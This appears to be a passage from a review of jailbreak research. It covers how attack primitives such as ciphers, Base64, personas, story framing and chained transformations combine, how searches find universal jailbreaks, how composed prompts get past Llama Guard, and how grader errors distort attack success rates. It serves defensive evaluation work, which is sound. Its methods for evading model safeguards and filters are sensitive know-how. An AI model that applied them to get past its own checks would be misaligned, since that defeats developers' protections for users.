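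Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published by an industry and academic consortium, report that eleven attacks raised the share of unsafe answers across eight open models from 11.1% to 18.7%. They had to exclude a twelfth attack because of a limitation in their evaluator. That attack used framing and deception, which makes it one of the closest to reformulation, so the headline figures provide little evidence of how these models handle deceptive rewriting.

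### Rewriting as a defence

A defender can paraphrase an incoming prompt to try to remove whatever made the attack work. Zeng and colleagues found that this cut the success rate of their persuasive prompts against GPT-4 from 92% to 60%. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a version that makes several paraphrases and takes a vote, but attack success rose by 2.7 percentage points to 16%. On Granite, the most vulnerable model, it rose from 56% to 62.5%.

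The 2026 result is to be expected if the attack depends on the prompt's meaning, because a faithful paraphrase preserves that meaning. Zeng and colleagues may have seen a drop because they selected each prompt after it had worked, which took as many as 400 attempts. A prompt chosen that way may have worked partly because of lucky wording, which any paraphrase would change.

Rewriting is more useful for training a defence. Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers on synthetic harmful and harmless examples, along with language-model paraphrases, translations and other transformed versions of them. Each version kept the label of the original. Adding more kinds of transformation generally made the classifiers more robust.

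Drift in meaning also causes errors in a classifier's training data. If a paraphrase makes a harmful question innocent but keeps the "harmful" label, the classifier learns to block innocent questions.

Sharma and colleagues also used automated red teaming. They gave a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and a set of forbidden questions, and had it write new attacks from them. For long or multi-turn attacks, the model first wrote a template and then filled it in. The researchers warn that weak attacks in the training data can make a classifier worse, and recommend checking that each attack gets a harmful answer from a helpful-only model.

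### WildTeaming and WildJailbreak

The WildTeaming project took its descriptions of known techniques from real conversations with chatbots, whose users had not been hired or instructed to attack them. The researchers collected about 16,850 prompts from two public chat archives. They identified 35 tactics by hand in a sample of about 200 prompts, then had GPT-4 label tactics in the rest and describe any new ones. This produced about 105,000 mentions of tactics, which they merged into about 5,700 clusters. Earlier research had not systematically documented some of these tactics, such as putting a content warning before the harmful material or disguising the material as humour.

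To build an attack, WildTeaming picks several tactics at random and has a language model apply them to a base request. One classifier removes results that have gone off topic, and another removes those that have become low-risk. On Vicuna, these two filters left the success rate at 95% but cut the average number of prompts needed from 3.6 to 2.5.

The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 pairs of prompts and responses. The prompts include harmful and harmless requests, each in plain form and with jailbreak tactics applied. Training on harmless requests written as jailbreaks teaches a model to judge the request itself instead of refusing anything that looks like an attack. Maple and colleagues found that three of their five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts than to plain requests, perhaps because the models recognised the jailbreak's form and refused. Testing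 them on harmless prompts in the same form would show whether that is the reason.

WildTeaming also measured variety by checking how often a method could find one distinct successful attack on the same request in 30 tries, how often it could find two, and so on up to five. Averaged over these five success rates, WildTeaming's method scored 60% against GPT-4, while PAIR scored 45%. Two attacks counted as distinct if they scored low enough on a standard measure of text similarity, so two wordings of the same trick can count as different attacks.

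The 5,700 clusters also overstate the variety. The successful attacks on each target contained only 39 to 61 distinct tactics, compared with 26 to 30 for PAIR. The chat archives yielded far more clusters than PAIR's output (5,688 against 162), but the researchers examined about 16,850 prompts from the archives and only 400 from PAIR.

The way the researchers collected the prompts narrowed the range further. They used only single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged, and kept a prompt only if it got a harmful answer from a 7-billion-parameter model with light safety training. The prompts therefore exclude escalation over several turns and attacks subtle enough to escape the filter. They probably also exclude most ciphers, because a model that small could seldom decode them.

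*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) criticises WildTeaming for choosing tactics at random and learning nothing from earlier successes. This is a drawback when the aim is to break one model quickly. But random choice has an advantage for producing training data, because a search that favours what has already worked tends to produce similar attacks.

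## How primitives combine

WildTeaming gives a language model several tactics and lets it blend them into one prompt. The prompt may work, but a tester cannot easily tell what each tactic contributed. Researchers who study how primitives interact usually compose them instead, as h4rm3l does, applying each one to the previous one's output.

### Order and validity

The order of two primitives sometimes makes no difference, but it can also determine whether anyone can read the result. Simple changes to the question "How do I bake bread?" show both cases.

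| First | Then | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shift letters by 3 | Reverse the text | Same text as in the opposite order |
| Shift letters by 3 | Shift letters by 10 | Same text as a single shift of 13 |
| Shift letters by 13 | Shift letters by 13 | The plain question again |
| Capitalise | Encode in Base64 | Decodes to the question in capitals |
| Encode in Base64 | Capitalise | No longer decodes to the question |

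A letter shift replaces letters without moving them, and a reversal only changes their order, so the two don't interfere with each other. Capitalising Base64 text produces a composite that is invalid for every target, because upper-case and lower-case letters are different symbols in Base64 and no decoder can restore the lost information. Other composites are invalid only for some targets, because a model that can read two encodings separately may fail when one is inside the other.

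Order matters less for primitives that occupy different parts of the input. For example, a persona in the system prompt always comes before a follow-up sent after the first reply. Whether such a combination is valid depends mostly on whether its parts make sense together. A persona who speaks only in rhyme fits badly with a demand for a spreadsheet.

### When two primitives help each other

Suppose a tester measures the ASR of primitive A alone, B alone, both together, and neither. The interaction between them is

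$$I=\mathrm{ASR}_{AB}-\mathrm{ASR}_{A}-\mathrm{ASR}_{B}+\mathrm{ASR}_{0}$$

If the interaction, I, is zero, the two effects add up. In the CipherChat ablations on GPT-4, two components scored 1.0% and 2.0% separately and 68.3% together, while the plain request scored 0%. Addition alone would have given 3%, so the interaction was about 65 percentage points.

A negative value has several possible causes. Two personas may do the same job, so the second adds nothing. One primitive may make the other unreadable. Or A may already succeed on 90% of requests, which leaves B at most 10 percentage points to add, however useful it is elsewhere. A tester has to read the prompts and replies to tell which cause applies.

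*Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often pairing primitives helps. The researchers tested all 132 ordered pairs of twelve primitives, which they call mutators, on 520 harmful requests. Each mutator instructed a language model to rewrite the prompt in one way, such as translating it or setting it in a story. The targets were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model. The researchers chose older models because newer ones might have blocked all the weak attacks and left no differences to study.

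Most mutators were weak when used alone. The average ASR was 7.0% on GPT-4 Turbo, 11.9% on DeepSeek and 14.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The story mutator was the exception, at 47% to 70%.

A pair counted as a success only if both changes survived in the final prompt and the pair beat the better of its two parts. Many pairs failed the first condition. When the first mutator scattered symbols through the words, most pairs left no prompt in which both changes survived. Enciphering followed by paraphrasing also failed, presumably because the paraphrasing model could not work with the enciphered text. False premises and bad arguments added by a mutator survived much more often, in one case in about 420 of the 520 prompts on average.

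Some of these failures come from how the primitives were combined. A language model that rewrites a whole prompt can erase an earlier change, whereas a program that adds a fixed paragraph leaves the rest intact. Bugnot and colleagues' results therefore apply more to careless chaining than to a toolkit that puts each primitive in its own part of the prompt.

Depending on the model, only 5% to 14% of all 132 pairs (roughly 7 to 18) met both conditions, and no pair helped on all three models. Bugnot and colleagues had first set aside about half the pairs for each model because the two changes survived together too rarely to give a stable score. Among the pairs that remained, the share that met both conditions was about twice as high.

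The comparison has two other weaknesses. The ASR of a pair covers only the requests on which both changes survived, while the ASR of each part covers all 520, so a pair can appear to help because its surviving requests were easier. The comparison also counted any lead as a success, however small. The cut-off for DeepSeek was 134 surviving requests, and at a true ASR of 10%, a sample of that size has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, so some pairs may have led by chance.

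Requiring a pair to beat its better part is also a lenient test when an attacker can send more than one prompt. Suppose A and B each succeed on 40% of requests, independently. If the attacker sent both separately, at least one would succeed on 64% of requests. A pair that scored 50% would pass the test but do worse than its parts sent separately. The test is strict, however, for any pair that includes the story mutator. Adding the story mutator to a weak mutator greatly raised the weak one's score, but the pair generally did worse than the story mutator alone.

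### How the space grows

If only a small share of combinations work, the number of combinations to search matters. With FAR.AI's 67 primitives, that number grows quickly as the rules allow more parts per combination.

| What a variant may contain | Combinations |
|---|---|
| One of 23 core strategies | 23 |
| Also any set of 21 supporting primitives | 48 million |
| Also up to one of 17 transformations | 868 million |
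| Also up to one of 6 follow-ups | 6.1 billion |
| The same, with up to two transformations in order | 98 billion |

The fourth row is the unrestricted total given earlier. Timm and colleagues put the number of valid combinations only in the hundreds of millions, so their compatibility rules must exclude at least five of every six. They limit each combination to one transformation, and the last row shows the total with two. There are 17 × 16 = 272 ordered pairs of different transformations, so using two instead of one multiplies the total by about sixteen.

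Nearly all of this growth comes from the supporting primitives, and much of it is less impressive than it looks because the average combination in the unrestricted space contains ten or eleven of them, more than most people would assemble by hand. Only about 4.5 million combinations, less than 0.1% of the total, contain three or fewer supporting primitives.

Even so, nobody can test every combination. Applying a hundred million variants to each of FAR.AI's 360 base requests would produce 36 billion prompts for each model. Testers have to sample at random, rely on experience, or use the target model's answers to guide a search. Doumbouya and colleagues used a guided search, and Timm and colleagues compared random sampling with relying on experience.

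### A search guided by the target

Each attack in h4rm3l is a short program, so a language model can write new ones. In each round of the search by Doumbouya and colleagues, a helper model received 15 example programs and proposed 20 more. The system tested each valid proposal on five harmful requests and added it to the pool of examples if it scored above the pool's average. In the best version, the system was more likely to choose high-scoring programs as examples, and this preference grew stronger over time, so the search explored widely at first and later concentrated on what had worked.

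Against GPT-4o, the twenty best attacks reached an average attack success rate (ASR) of more than 80% within ten rounds. Reaching that level against Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B took more than sixty rounds. Of the 15,891 new attacks in the full dataset, 2,656 (about one in six) had an estimated ASR of 40% or more.

Each estimated ASR rests on five requests, so two successes are enough for 40%. An attack with a true ASR of 20% would get at least two successes about a quarter of the time, so the 2,656 probably include many attacks with true ASRs below their estimates. The automatic grader adds more error, because only 72% of the responses it marked harmful were harmful according to human labels.

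The researchers then ran the ten best attacks for each target on 50 requests to get a firmer estimate. The highest ASR was 94% for GPT-4o, 90% for Llama 3 70B, 88% for GPT-3.5, 82% for Claude 3 Haiku, 74% for Llama 3 8B and 44% for Claude 3 Sonnet. These beat the best of 22 published attacks by 10 to 50 points. The two Claude figures are not comparable with the rest because Anthropic had noticed the stream of harmful content and added filters to the researchers' account before this test. A company that hosts a model can see a long search run against it.

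In the h4rm3l search, attacks made of more primitives generally scored higher, while Bugnot and colleagues found that most pairs do not help. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies sampled different things. Bugnot and colleagues ran every pair, whereas the h4rm3l search built on programs that had already done well. Its longer programs may have scored higher partly because they were built from better programs. A fair test of length would remove one primitive at a time from the finished attacks and measure each again.

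Attacks optimised for one model rarely did as well on another. However, attacks on one Anthropic or OpenAI model partly carried over to the same company's other model, and the best attacks on any of the six targets worked well on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The best attacks on Llama 3 70B did not carry over to Llama 3 8B, although Meta made both. Small rewordings of one attack could also change its score a great deal.

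### FAR.AI's random and expert variants

In the test by Timm and colleagues, a program randomly chose supporting primitives, a transformation and a follow-up for each of 1,000 variants, subject to the validity rules. A red teamer specified the other 500, using only primitives that tend to work. Both sets were split roughly equally among the 23 core strategies, so the red teamer could not just refine one favourite.

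Running every variant on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 attacks per model. The researchers instead narrowed the tests in stages, deciding separately for each combination of variant, model and domain whether to keep testing it.

| Stage | Requests per domain | Share that must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 others | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

The first stage needs only 60,000 attacks per model. Its threshold is lower than the final one because eight requests give only a rough estimate. If each request is an independent trial, a variant with a true success rate of 75% has about a 3% chance of being dropped, and one with a rate of 25% has about an 11% chance of passing. The later stages remove most of the weak variants that pass by luck. The funnel therefore drops few universal jailbreaks, but it does not give precise scores for the variants it drops.

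The researchers ran most models at a high reasoning setting, which generally makes them harder to jailbreak because longer reasoning gives them more chance to detect a suspicious request. They screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium setting and would have retested at high any variant that passed.

On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random variants and 77% of the expert ones were universal jailbreaks, which made the expert ones about 12 times as likely to be universal. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%, so the expert ones were about 26 times as likely. No variant was universal on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only one person chose the expert variants, so another expert might do much better or worse.

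Random search was still cheap. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak this way costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, if the attacker already has the researchers' software. An attacker without it would have to build something similar first.

Most of the random successes were universal in only one of the five domains, while the expert's were more often universal in three or more. But none of the 385 expert successes on Grok 4.5 was universal in biology, whereas ten combinations had been on the previous version, Grok 4.3. The same combinations could still work in other domains, so a developer that reports better protection in one domain has not necessarily fixed the general weakness.

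The researchers measured each primitive's marginal lift, which is the success rate of random variants that included it minus the rate of those that did not. The random set suits this calculation because its primitives vary independently. The expert had favoured a few primitives with positive lift, and several that the expert avoided had little effect or made attacks worse. Some primitives helped on both weak models and in all domains, while others helped for some models or domains and hurt for others.

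Marginal lift is an average over everything else in the variant, so it can hide interactions. A primitive that adds twenty points with one core strategy and removes twenty with another has a lift near zero. To measure an interaction between two primitives, a tester needs variants with both, with each one alone, and with neither, and enough variants of each kind. With 21 supporting primitives there are 210 pairs to compare, and each comparison needs more variants when successes are rarer.

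The two searches found the models weak in much the same places. Across ten combinations of model and domain, the rank correlation between the two searches' success rates was 0.93, where 1 would mean identical order. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise improved attacks on weak points that random search had already found.

That conclusion is reasonable but has two limits. The ten combinations come only from Grok and Gemini, so a general difference between the two models would raise the correlation even if the two searches ranked the domains differently within each model. Both searches also drew on the same 67 primitives, so neither could expose a weakness that none of those primitives reaches. A developer with a weak model can use a random sample to see which domains need work first, but the sample is a poor guide to how bad the problem is, since 6% of random variants succeeded, compared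 with 77% of expert variants built from the same primitives.

### Chains of transformations

FAR.AI limits each variant to one transformation to keep prompts readable, which appears to conflict with published successes using chains of transformations. *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions* (Huang, 2024) reports that random chains obtained harmful answers to 84% to 91% of 320 requests on leading models of the time. Timm and colleagues do not report how often models fail to parse a chain.

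Huang wrote twenty transformations, each with a program to undo it, so that software could decode a chained reply by undoing each step in turn. Twenty transformations give 380 ordered pairs and 6,840 ordered triples without repeats. Some combinations make no sense, such as rearranging words after converting them to binary, but thousands remain. The prompt explains the chain to the target model step by step with a worked example, which makes it easier to follow than chained text without an explanation.

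Huang counted an attack as successful if any of 25 random chains got a harmful answer to the request, and reports low success for a single try. If every try had the same independent chance of success, the 25-try rates of 83.8% and 91.2% would imply about 7% and 9% per try. The true averages are probably somewhat higher, because some requests are easier than others and repeated successes on the same request don't raise the 25-try rate.

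The two sources largely agree about the facts. FAR.AI was looking for single variants that succeed on at least three-quarters of requests. A chain that succeeds on 9% would pass even FAR.AI's first stage only about three times in a thousand, so leaving chains out was sensible for that purpose. But an attacker who wants one answer and can send 25 prompts doesn't need a universal jailbreak, and a defence tested only on FAR.AI's variants would not have been tested against that kind of attack.

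It's less clear that chaining itself made the attack stronger. Huang also ran the twenty transformations individually, counted the attack on a request as successful if any of them worked, and got results comparable to those for 25 random chains. Chaining seems mainly to have given the attacker more variants to try, each about as effective as a single transformation. The chains are still a problem for a filter that decodes prompts before screening them, because it would need several thousand decoding sequences to cover them, compared with twenty decoders for the single transformations. A limit on repeated suspicious requests from one account would reduce the number of tries, whatever the encoding.

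The models Huang tested date from 2024 and may have failed on many chains because they could not decode them. Newer models might decode more chains but also refuse more of them. A current test would need to report decoding and refusal separately, by asking the model to decode harmless chained questions alongside the harmful ones.

### How combinations look to a filter

A composite can also succeed by getting past a classifier outside the model. Hossain and colleagues compared how Llama Guard 3 labelled plain harmful requests with how it labelled composed versions of them, each made using one of 912 strategies, most of which contain several tactics. The results varied by category, as three of the categories show.

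| Request category | Rows | Plain, labelled safe | Composed, labelled safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing backdoors | 922 | 8 (0.9%) | 445 (48%) |
| Stealing data | 2,760 | 8 (0.3%) | 1,212 (44%) |
| Denial of service | 3,654 | 1,681 (46%) | 1,918 (52%) |

The filter's apparent collapse in the first two rows rests on very few base requests. The dataset repeats each of its 125 requests once for each of 912 strategies, so the 922 entries in the backdoor row come almost entirely from one request. The filter caught that request in plain form but passed about half of its composed forms. The next two rows contain about three and four requests. Thousands of entries measure the variety of strategies fairly well, but they provide little evidence of how the filter would treat other requests in the same category.

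Two other classifiers, by contrast, flagged composed prompts more often than plain ones. The smaller version of Llama Prompt Guard 2 flagged 32% of plain prompts and 62% of composed ones, and the larger version flagged 2% and 60%. Meta built Prompt Guard to recognise jailbreak attempts, so it probably detects the wording that the strategies add, while Llama Guard detects harmful subjects, which the same wording can hide. If so, a developer could gain from running both, but would also need to test the combination on harmless prompts that use role-play or forceful language.

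These counts don't measure whether an attack worked. Llama Guard 3 may have labelled a composed prompt safe because its meaning had drifted and it was no longer harmful, and the model may still have refused a prompt that got past the filter.

### The jailbreak tax

An attack that gets an answer may also make the answer worse, because the model has to decode the request, keep up a role or write in an odd format while it works on the problem. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues named this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025). Adding primitives usually adds to these demands, so the loss in quality limits how much an attacker gains.

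A tester can measure how much an attack reduces a model's accuracy by applying the attack to harmless exam questions with known answers. Cunningham and colleagues did this on Claude Opus 4 with the hardest part of GPQA, using two attacks that had helped red teamers evade older classifiers. Both attacks split the request into pieces across a longer text and made the model disguise its reply.

| Condition | Correct answers |
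|---|---|
| No attack | 74.2% |
| Attack with the smaller loss | 49% |
| Attack with the larger loss | 32.3% |

GPQA questions have four choices, so guessing scores 25%. The more damaging attack removed about 85% of the model's accuracy above that level, and the other removed about half. A high attack success rate (ASR) for the first would greatly overstate its usefulness to someone who needs correct technical answers. The difference between the two losses is as important as the size of either, and Cunningham and colleagues took it as a sign that attackers could probably find other disguises that reduce accuracy less.

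The jailbreak tax may not affect newer models. Timm and colleagues report that Zhu, Wang and colleagues found, in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), that the loss disappears as models become more capable. This is plausible because a model that easily understands a disguised question has more capacity left to answer it. The tax would then be another protection that depends on the model's limits, like its inability to read a cipher or a rare language.

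The figures for Claude Opus 4 do not contradict this, since they cover two demanding attacks on a model from 2025. The size of the tax also depends on the defence. A weakly protected model may answer after a light change of wording, which carries almost no tax, while good classifiers push attackers towards heavier disguises. A developer can learn how much help attackers get from its system by measuring the tax on the attacks that still work against it. An average over every published attack would include disguises that attackers of that system don't need.

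FAR.AI's test does not show how much the jailbreaks reduced the accuracy of answers from Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because its graders checked whether answers were specific, relevant and actionable, but not whether they were correct. Timm and colleagues argue that the gap between the weak and strong models is too large for this loss of accuracy (the jailbreak tax) to explain. Their argument is convincing for the models' ranking, but it does not establish how much a successful variant would help an attacker. Measuring that would require applying the same variants to harmless questions with known answers.

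## Turning combinations into an attack dataset

A program that combines primitives can write a million attack prompts, but they may make a poor test. Some prompts may ask for things the model would provide without a jailbreak. Others may be unreadable, repeat one another, or draw replies that the grader misjudges. Each of these faults changes the ASR even if the defence stays the same.

### Choosing the base requests

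A base request should be harmful regardless of its wording. "How do I pick a lock so that I can rob my neighbour?" sounds harmful, but without its last few words it is a hobbyist's question. An attack that drops those words and gets an answer has not defeated a safeguard. Timm and colleagues therefore built half of their 360 requests around technical content with little legitimate use, and made the other half less technical but openly harmful in aim. Each domain has 36 requests of each kind, so a variant that needs 54 successes out of 72 must succeed on at least 18 of each.

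For the technical half, a jailbroken open-weight model drafted 15 candidate requests in each of 30 subject areas. Three other models rated the drafts, and the researchers kept six per area. Two outside experts then judged whether each request made technical sense, was harmful beyond ordinary dual use, and could be made to sound innocent without changing its content. The experts agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where procedures often have industrial or educational uses.

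The researchers also sent every request to each model ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 requests at least once, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. Seven of Grok's 15 were in the radiological and nuclear domain. Even if a jailbreak always succeeded on those seven, it would still have to succeed on 47 of the domain's other 65 requests, or 72%, to count as universal there, so the seven hardly affect the result.

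As a further check, the researchers asked the four models to classify each request as harmful or safe. Only one of the 1,440 verdicts was "safe". But they counted a blocked question as "harmful", and Anthropic's interface had blocked every plain request to Claude Fable 5 before the model could reply. Claude Fable 5's perfect score may therefore reflect the filter more than the model's judgement.

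Some requests are also much harder to get answered than others. In Anthropic's bug bounty, the easiest of the ten questions was answered in more than 30 reports and the hardest in only four. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a malicious person would need answered.

### Anthropic's dataset and its filter

To test their later classifiers automatically, Sharma and colleagues applied combinations of primitives to ten questions about chemical weapons, following the h4rm3l approach. The primitives came from published jailbreaks, new attacks that Anthropic's red teamers had found against prototypes, and text transformations such as ciphers, translation and rewriting by a language model. They held out a subset of 5,681 attempts. They recommend combining jailbreaks because combinations are more likely to succeed, which gives developers a more reliable measure of progress.

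The researchers then ran the prompts on a helpful-only model, used language models to judge the answers, and dropped the prompts that failed to get a harmful answer. A prompt can fail this test because the model cannot read it, because a rewriter has changed the question, or because even a helpful-only model occasionally refuses. Without the filter, such prompts would count as successes for the defence.

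The filter can introduce its own biases, including one from the limits of the helpful-only model's abilities. If that model cannot read a cipher, the filter discards every prompt written in it, although a newer model may read the cipher easily. A developer should therefore keep the discarded prompts and filter the whole pool again for each new model.

Chance also affects which prompts are kept. Suppose a prompt gets a harmful answer from the helpful-only model three times in ten. If it is tested only once, it will be discarded 70% of the time, even though an attacker could send it again. Testing it five times and keeping it if any trial succeeds would retain it 83% of the time.

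The filter could also exclude an entire attack method. Some red teamers in the bounty split a harmful task into questions that looked harmless. If no single reply is harmful, a filter that judges one reply at a time will discard every prompt of this kind, even if the replies together complete the task.

Filtering can also upset the balance between types of attack. Suppose a tester starts with 500 translated prompts and 500 in chained ciphers, and 400 of the translations and 20 of the ciphers survive. If the defence stops every translation but none of the ciphers, the ASR is under 5%, because only 20 of the 420 remaining prompts are ciphers. The average of the two types' success rates is 50%. Testers should count the survivors of each type and report an ASR for each. Sharma and colleagues similarly advise developers to check whether a new system that looks better overall has become vulnerable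 to a particular type of jailbreak.

Outside testers rarely have a helpful-only version of a commercial model, but they can show that an attack works by using it successfully on another model. The 63 random variants that were universal on Grok 4.5 clearly work, so their failure on Claude Fable 5 is informative. The other 937 are harder to interpret, because some may be sound attacks that Grok resisted and others may be prompts that no model could follow.

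### Grading against a rubric

Rather than only check for refusals, Sharma and colleagues compared each reply with what an unrestricted model would say:

1. They sampled five answers to the plain question from a helpful-only model. A language model listed the key phrases in each answer by topic, then merged the lists into one rubric of points that recurred.
2. A language model read the attack prompt and worked out whether the reply would be in Base64 or some other disguise. If so, it wrote instructions for undoing the disguise, and a second step used them to put the reply into plain English.
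3. A grader counted how many of the rubric's topics the plain reply covered.
4. Another model call received the original question, the reply and the count, and decided whether the reply answered the question.

A separate classifier removed refusals. The researchers split the third and fourth steps because the system then marked fewer harmless replies as harmful.

The instructions for writing rubrics exclude words from the question, since a reply could otherwise score points by repeating the question. They also exclude words likely to appear in a refusal and, in most cases, general knowledge and safety advice.

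The pass mark depends on α, the average number of rubric topics that a helpful-only answer covers. In the automated tests, a reply had to cover at least

$$\max(2,\lceil \alpha/4\rceil)$$

topics. The required 25% is therefore a share of what a typical unrestricted answer covers, which is usually about two-thirds of the rubric. If the rubric has twelve topics and a typical answer covers eight, two topics are enough. The bug bounty required half of α, or four topics in this example, but omitted the fourth step. With so low a count in the automated tests, much depends on that final judgement.

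A rubric measures resemblance to the helpful-only model's answers, which may be wrong. If that model makes the same mistake in all five samples, the rubric will reward the mistake. A correct answer that uses a different method may score poorly. Long replies also have an advantage, because each extra paragraph may mention another topic on the list. Some participants in the bounty exploited this.

Timm and colleagues adapted the method for models whose helpful-only versions they could not use. For each rubric, they sampled ten replies from a jailbroken open-weight model, discarded the weak ones, and built the rubric from the rest. They labelled the rubric's topics as harmful or harmless and counted only the harmful ones. To pass, a reply had to cover at least half of the rubric's harmful content and score at least 0.75 out of 1 from each of two other graders, one for compliance and one for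 relevance. Since any one of the three graders can reject a reply, this method wrongly passes few replies but misses more real successes.

A grader should also judge only the text the attacker would have received, because an output classifier may stop a reply after the harmful part has appeared. Sharma and colleagues checked for this in about 10,000 replies to jailbreak prompts. Their system blocked 96.7% of them, but 117 of the replies that the output classifier cut short were still harmful up to the cut. Counting those as failures raises the failure rate from 3.3% to about 4.5%.

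### How grader errors change the result

To check their graders, Timm and colleagues had five of their red teamers label 600 replies by hand. The graders agreed with the final human labels on 89.0% of the replies. They wrongly marked 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. The labellers were not chemists or biologists and, like the graders, did not judge whether the replies were accurate.

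Doumbouya and colleagues tested the h4rm3l classifier on 122 replies. It was right on 78% of them, compared with 93% for the human annotators. The human figure is somewhat inflated, because the annotators' own consensus counted as the correct answer and some replies had only one annotator.

If the true ASR is a, and a grader misses a share u of successful attacks and wrongly passes a share v of failed ones, the measured ASR is on average

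$$m=a(1-u)+(1-a)v$$

For FAR.AI, u is 23.6% and v is 2.3%. The h4rm3l classifier found 76% of the harmful replies, so its u is 24%. Of the replies it flagged, 72% were harmful. If its 78% accuracy is for a choice between harmful and not harmful, these figures imply that v is 20.6%. But the classifier had three verdicts (refused, harmful and unclear). If the 78% covers all three and each verdict was equally common in the sample, as the sampling plan suggests, v is about 13.6%. The table gives both values of v.

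| True ASR | Measured by FAR.AI's graders | Measured by h4rm3l, v = 13.6% | Measured by h4rm3l, v = 20.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 17% | 23% |
| 50% | 39% | 45% | 48% |

At a true ASR of 50%, missed successes and false alarms partly cancel out. At 5%, there are 19 failed attacks for every successful one, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than real successes. With the h4rm3l classifier, a strong defence would look three to five times weaker than it is. If a developer cut the true ASR from 5% to 1%, the measured figure might fall only from 23% to 21%. Such a grader can still rank attacks during a search, but it is unsuitable for measuring a strong defence.

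Grader errors can also affect the helpful-only filter. If 16% of a pool's prompts worked, as in Anthropic's sample of bounty prompts, and a tester filtered the pool using a grader with FAR.AI's error rates, about 14% of the prompts that passed wouldn't actually work. With the h4rm3l classifier, roughly half wouldn't work. Most of the ineffective prompts would fail again when tested against the defence, making it look stronger than it is.

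FAR.AI's 23.6% is uncertain because of how the researchers chose the replies. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, they sampled about equal numbers of replies that the graders had passed and failed. Human labellers found 58 successful attacks among the 206 replies that the graders had failed, or 28%. Suppose the graders had passed only 20% of all replies in the full runs. At the sample's rates, they would have caught about 19 successes in every 100 replies and missed about 23. The true ASR would then be about 42%, and the graders would have missed more than half of the successes.

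The agreement figure may also be slightly high. The researchers had people recheck the 84 replies on which graders and labellers disagreed, without showing them either verdict. This changed 18 human labels and raised agreement from 86% to 89%. Nobody rechecked the replies on which graders and labellers had agreed, so any errors they shared remained.

Missed successes affect whether an attack meets FAR.AI's definition of a universal jailbreak. If the graders miss 23.6% of successes at random, an attack that works on every request will score about 76%, barely above the required 75%. In biology they missed a third, so a perfect attack would score only about 67%. The errors cannot be that uniform, since ten variants qualified in biology on Grok 4.3. But the graders were least sensitive in biology, which may partly explain why no variant was universal there on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The protection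 is probably also real, because the interfaces to both models blocked at least 80% of the plain biology requests.

The check provides no estimate of missed successes for the best-defended models, because none of the 200 replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 counted as a successful attack after the second look. The graders had counted two of GPT-5.5's 100 replies as successful, so a measured ASR of 2% on such a model could consist entirely of errors.

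### Repeated requests and near-duplicates

Hossain and colleagues' backdoor prompts were nearly all built from one request, and at least one other attack set has the same problem. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal signals. The attacks released with one of these detectors, MTK, included a set called SAA, in which each prompt combines a template with an optimised suffix. All the prompts in this set made the same request and differed mainly in their suffixes, so a detector could score well on the whole set by recognising the subject of that request.

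The researchers rebuilt the set with 850 different requests, 520 from the public list AdvBench and 330 from another list, HEx-PHI. Each new prompt kept the original template and one of the released suffixes. They also tested the requests without the suffixes, which helps show whether a detector reacts to the suffix or to the rest of the prompt.

Some prompts in the rebuilt set may no longer work as jailbreaks, because Tehabsim and colleagues did not optimise the suffixes again. They also audited the labels from two widely used graders, HarmBench's and StrongREJECT's, and found that the labels did not reliably track actionable harm. They therefore treat their results as the share of attack prompts detected, not the share of harmful answers prevented.

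Repeated requests also make an ASR look more precise than it is. Anthropic's held-out subset has 5,681 attempts but only ten questions, or about 568 attempts per question. Two attempts on the same question are likely to have similar outcomes, because some questions are easier to get answered than others. Suppose the correlation between such outcomes is 0.1. The formula used earlier for overlapping variants then gives

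$$10\times\frac{568}{1+567\times0.1}\approx 98$$

effective attempts. For a measured ASR of 5%, the standard error would be about 2.2 percentage points, instead of the 0.3 points that 5,681 independent attempts would give. The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, but at that value, adding more attacks on the same ten questions could never raise the effective number above 100.

Sharma and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals with the ordinary formula for independent trials. If the attacks are varied, those intervals are fairly accurate for these ten questions, but they are too narrow for chemical-weapons questions in general. Resampling whole questions, with all their attacks, instead of single attempts gives a more realistic interval. Even that interval will be rough with only ten questions, so adding questions is better than adding attacks on each one.

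### The matching harmless set

The choice of harmless prompts can change a false-positive rate severalfold. Tehabsim and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. When they applied the same thresholds to harmless messages from real chatbot users, MTK on Llama 2 flagged 23.6% in one collection and 20.0% in another. The calibration set was also small, with only 200 Dolly prompts, so the ten highest-scoring prompts determine a 5% threshold and the top two determine a 1% threshold.

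A sample of ordinary traffic is necessary, but it may contain few prompts that resemble the attacks. The dataset also needs harmless prompts on the same subjects and in the same forms as the attacks.

| Harmless prompts | Plain wording | Same primitives as the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary subjects | How do I bake bread? | The bread question in Base64 |
| Same subjects as the attacks | Are chemical weapons banned under international law? | The law question in Base64 |

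If a defence wrongly blocks the Base64 bread question but not the plain one, it is reacting to the encoding. If it blocks the plain law question, it is reacting to the subject. A tester who uses only the plain bread question will miss both problems.

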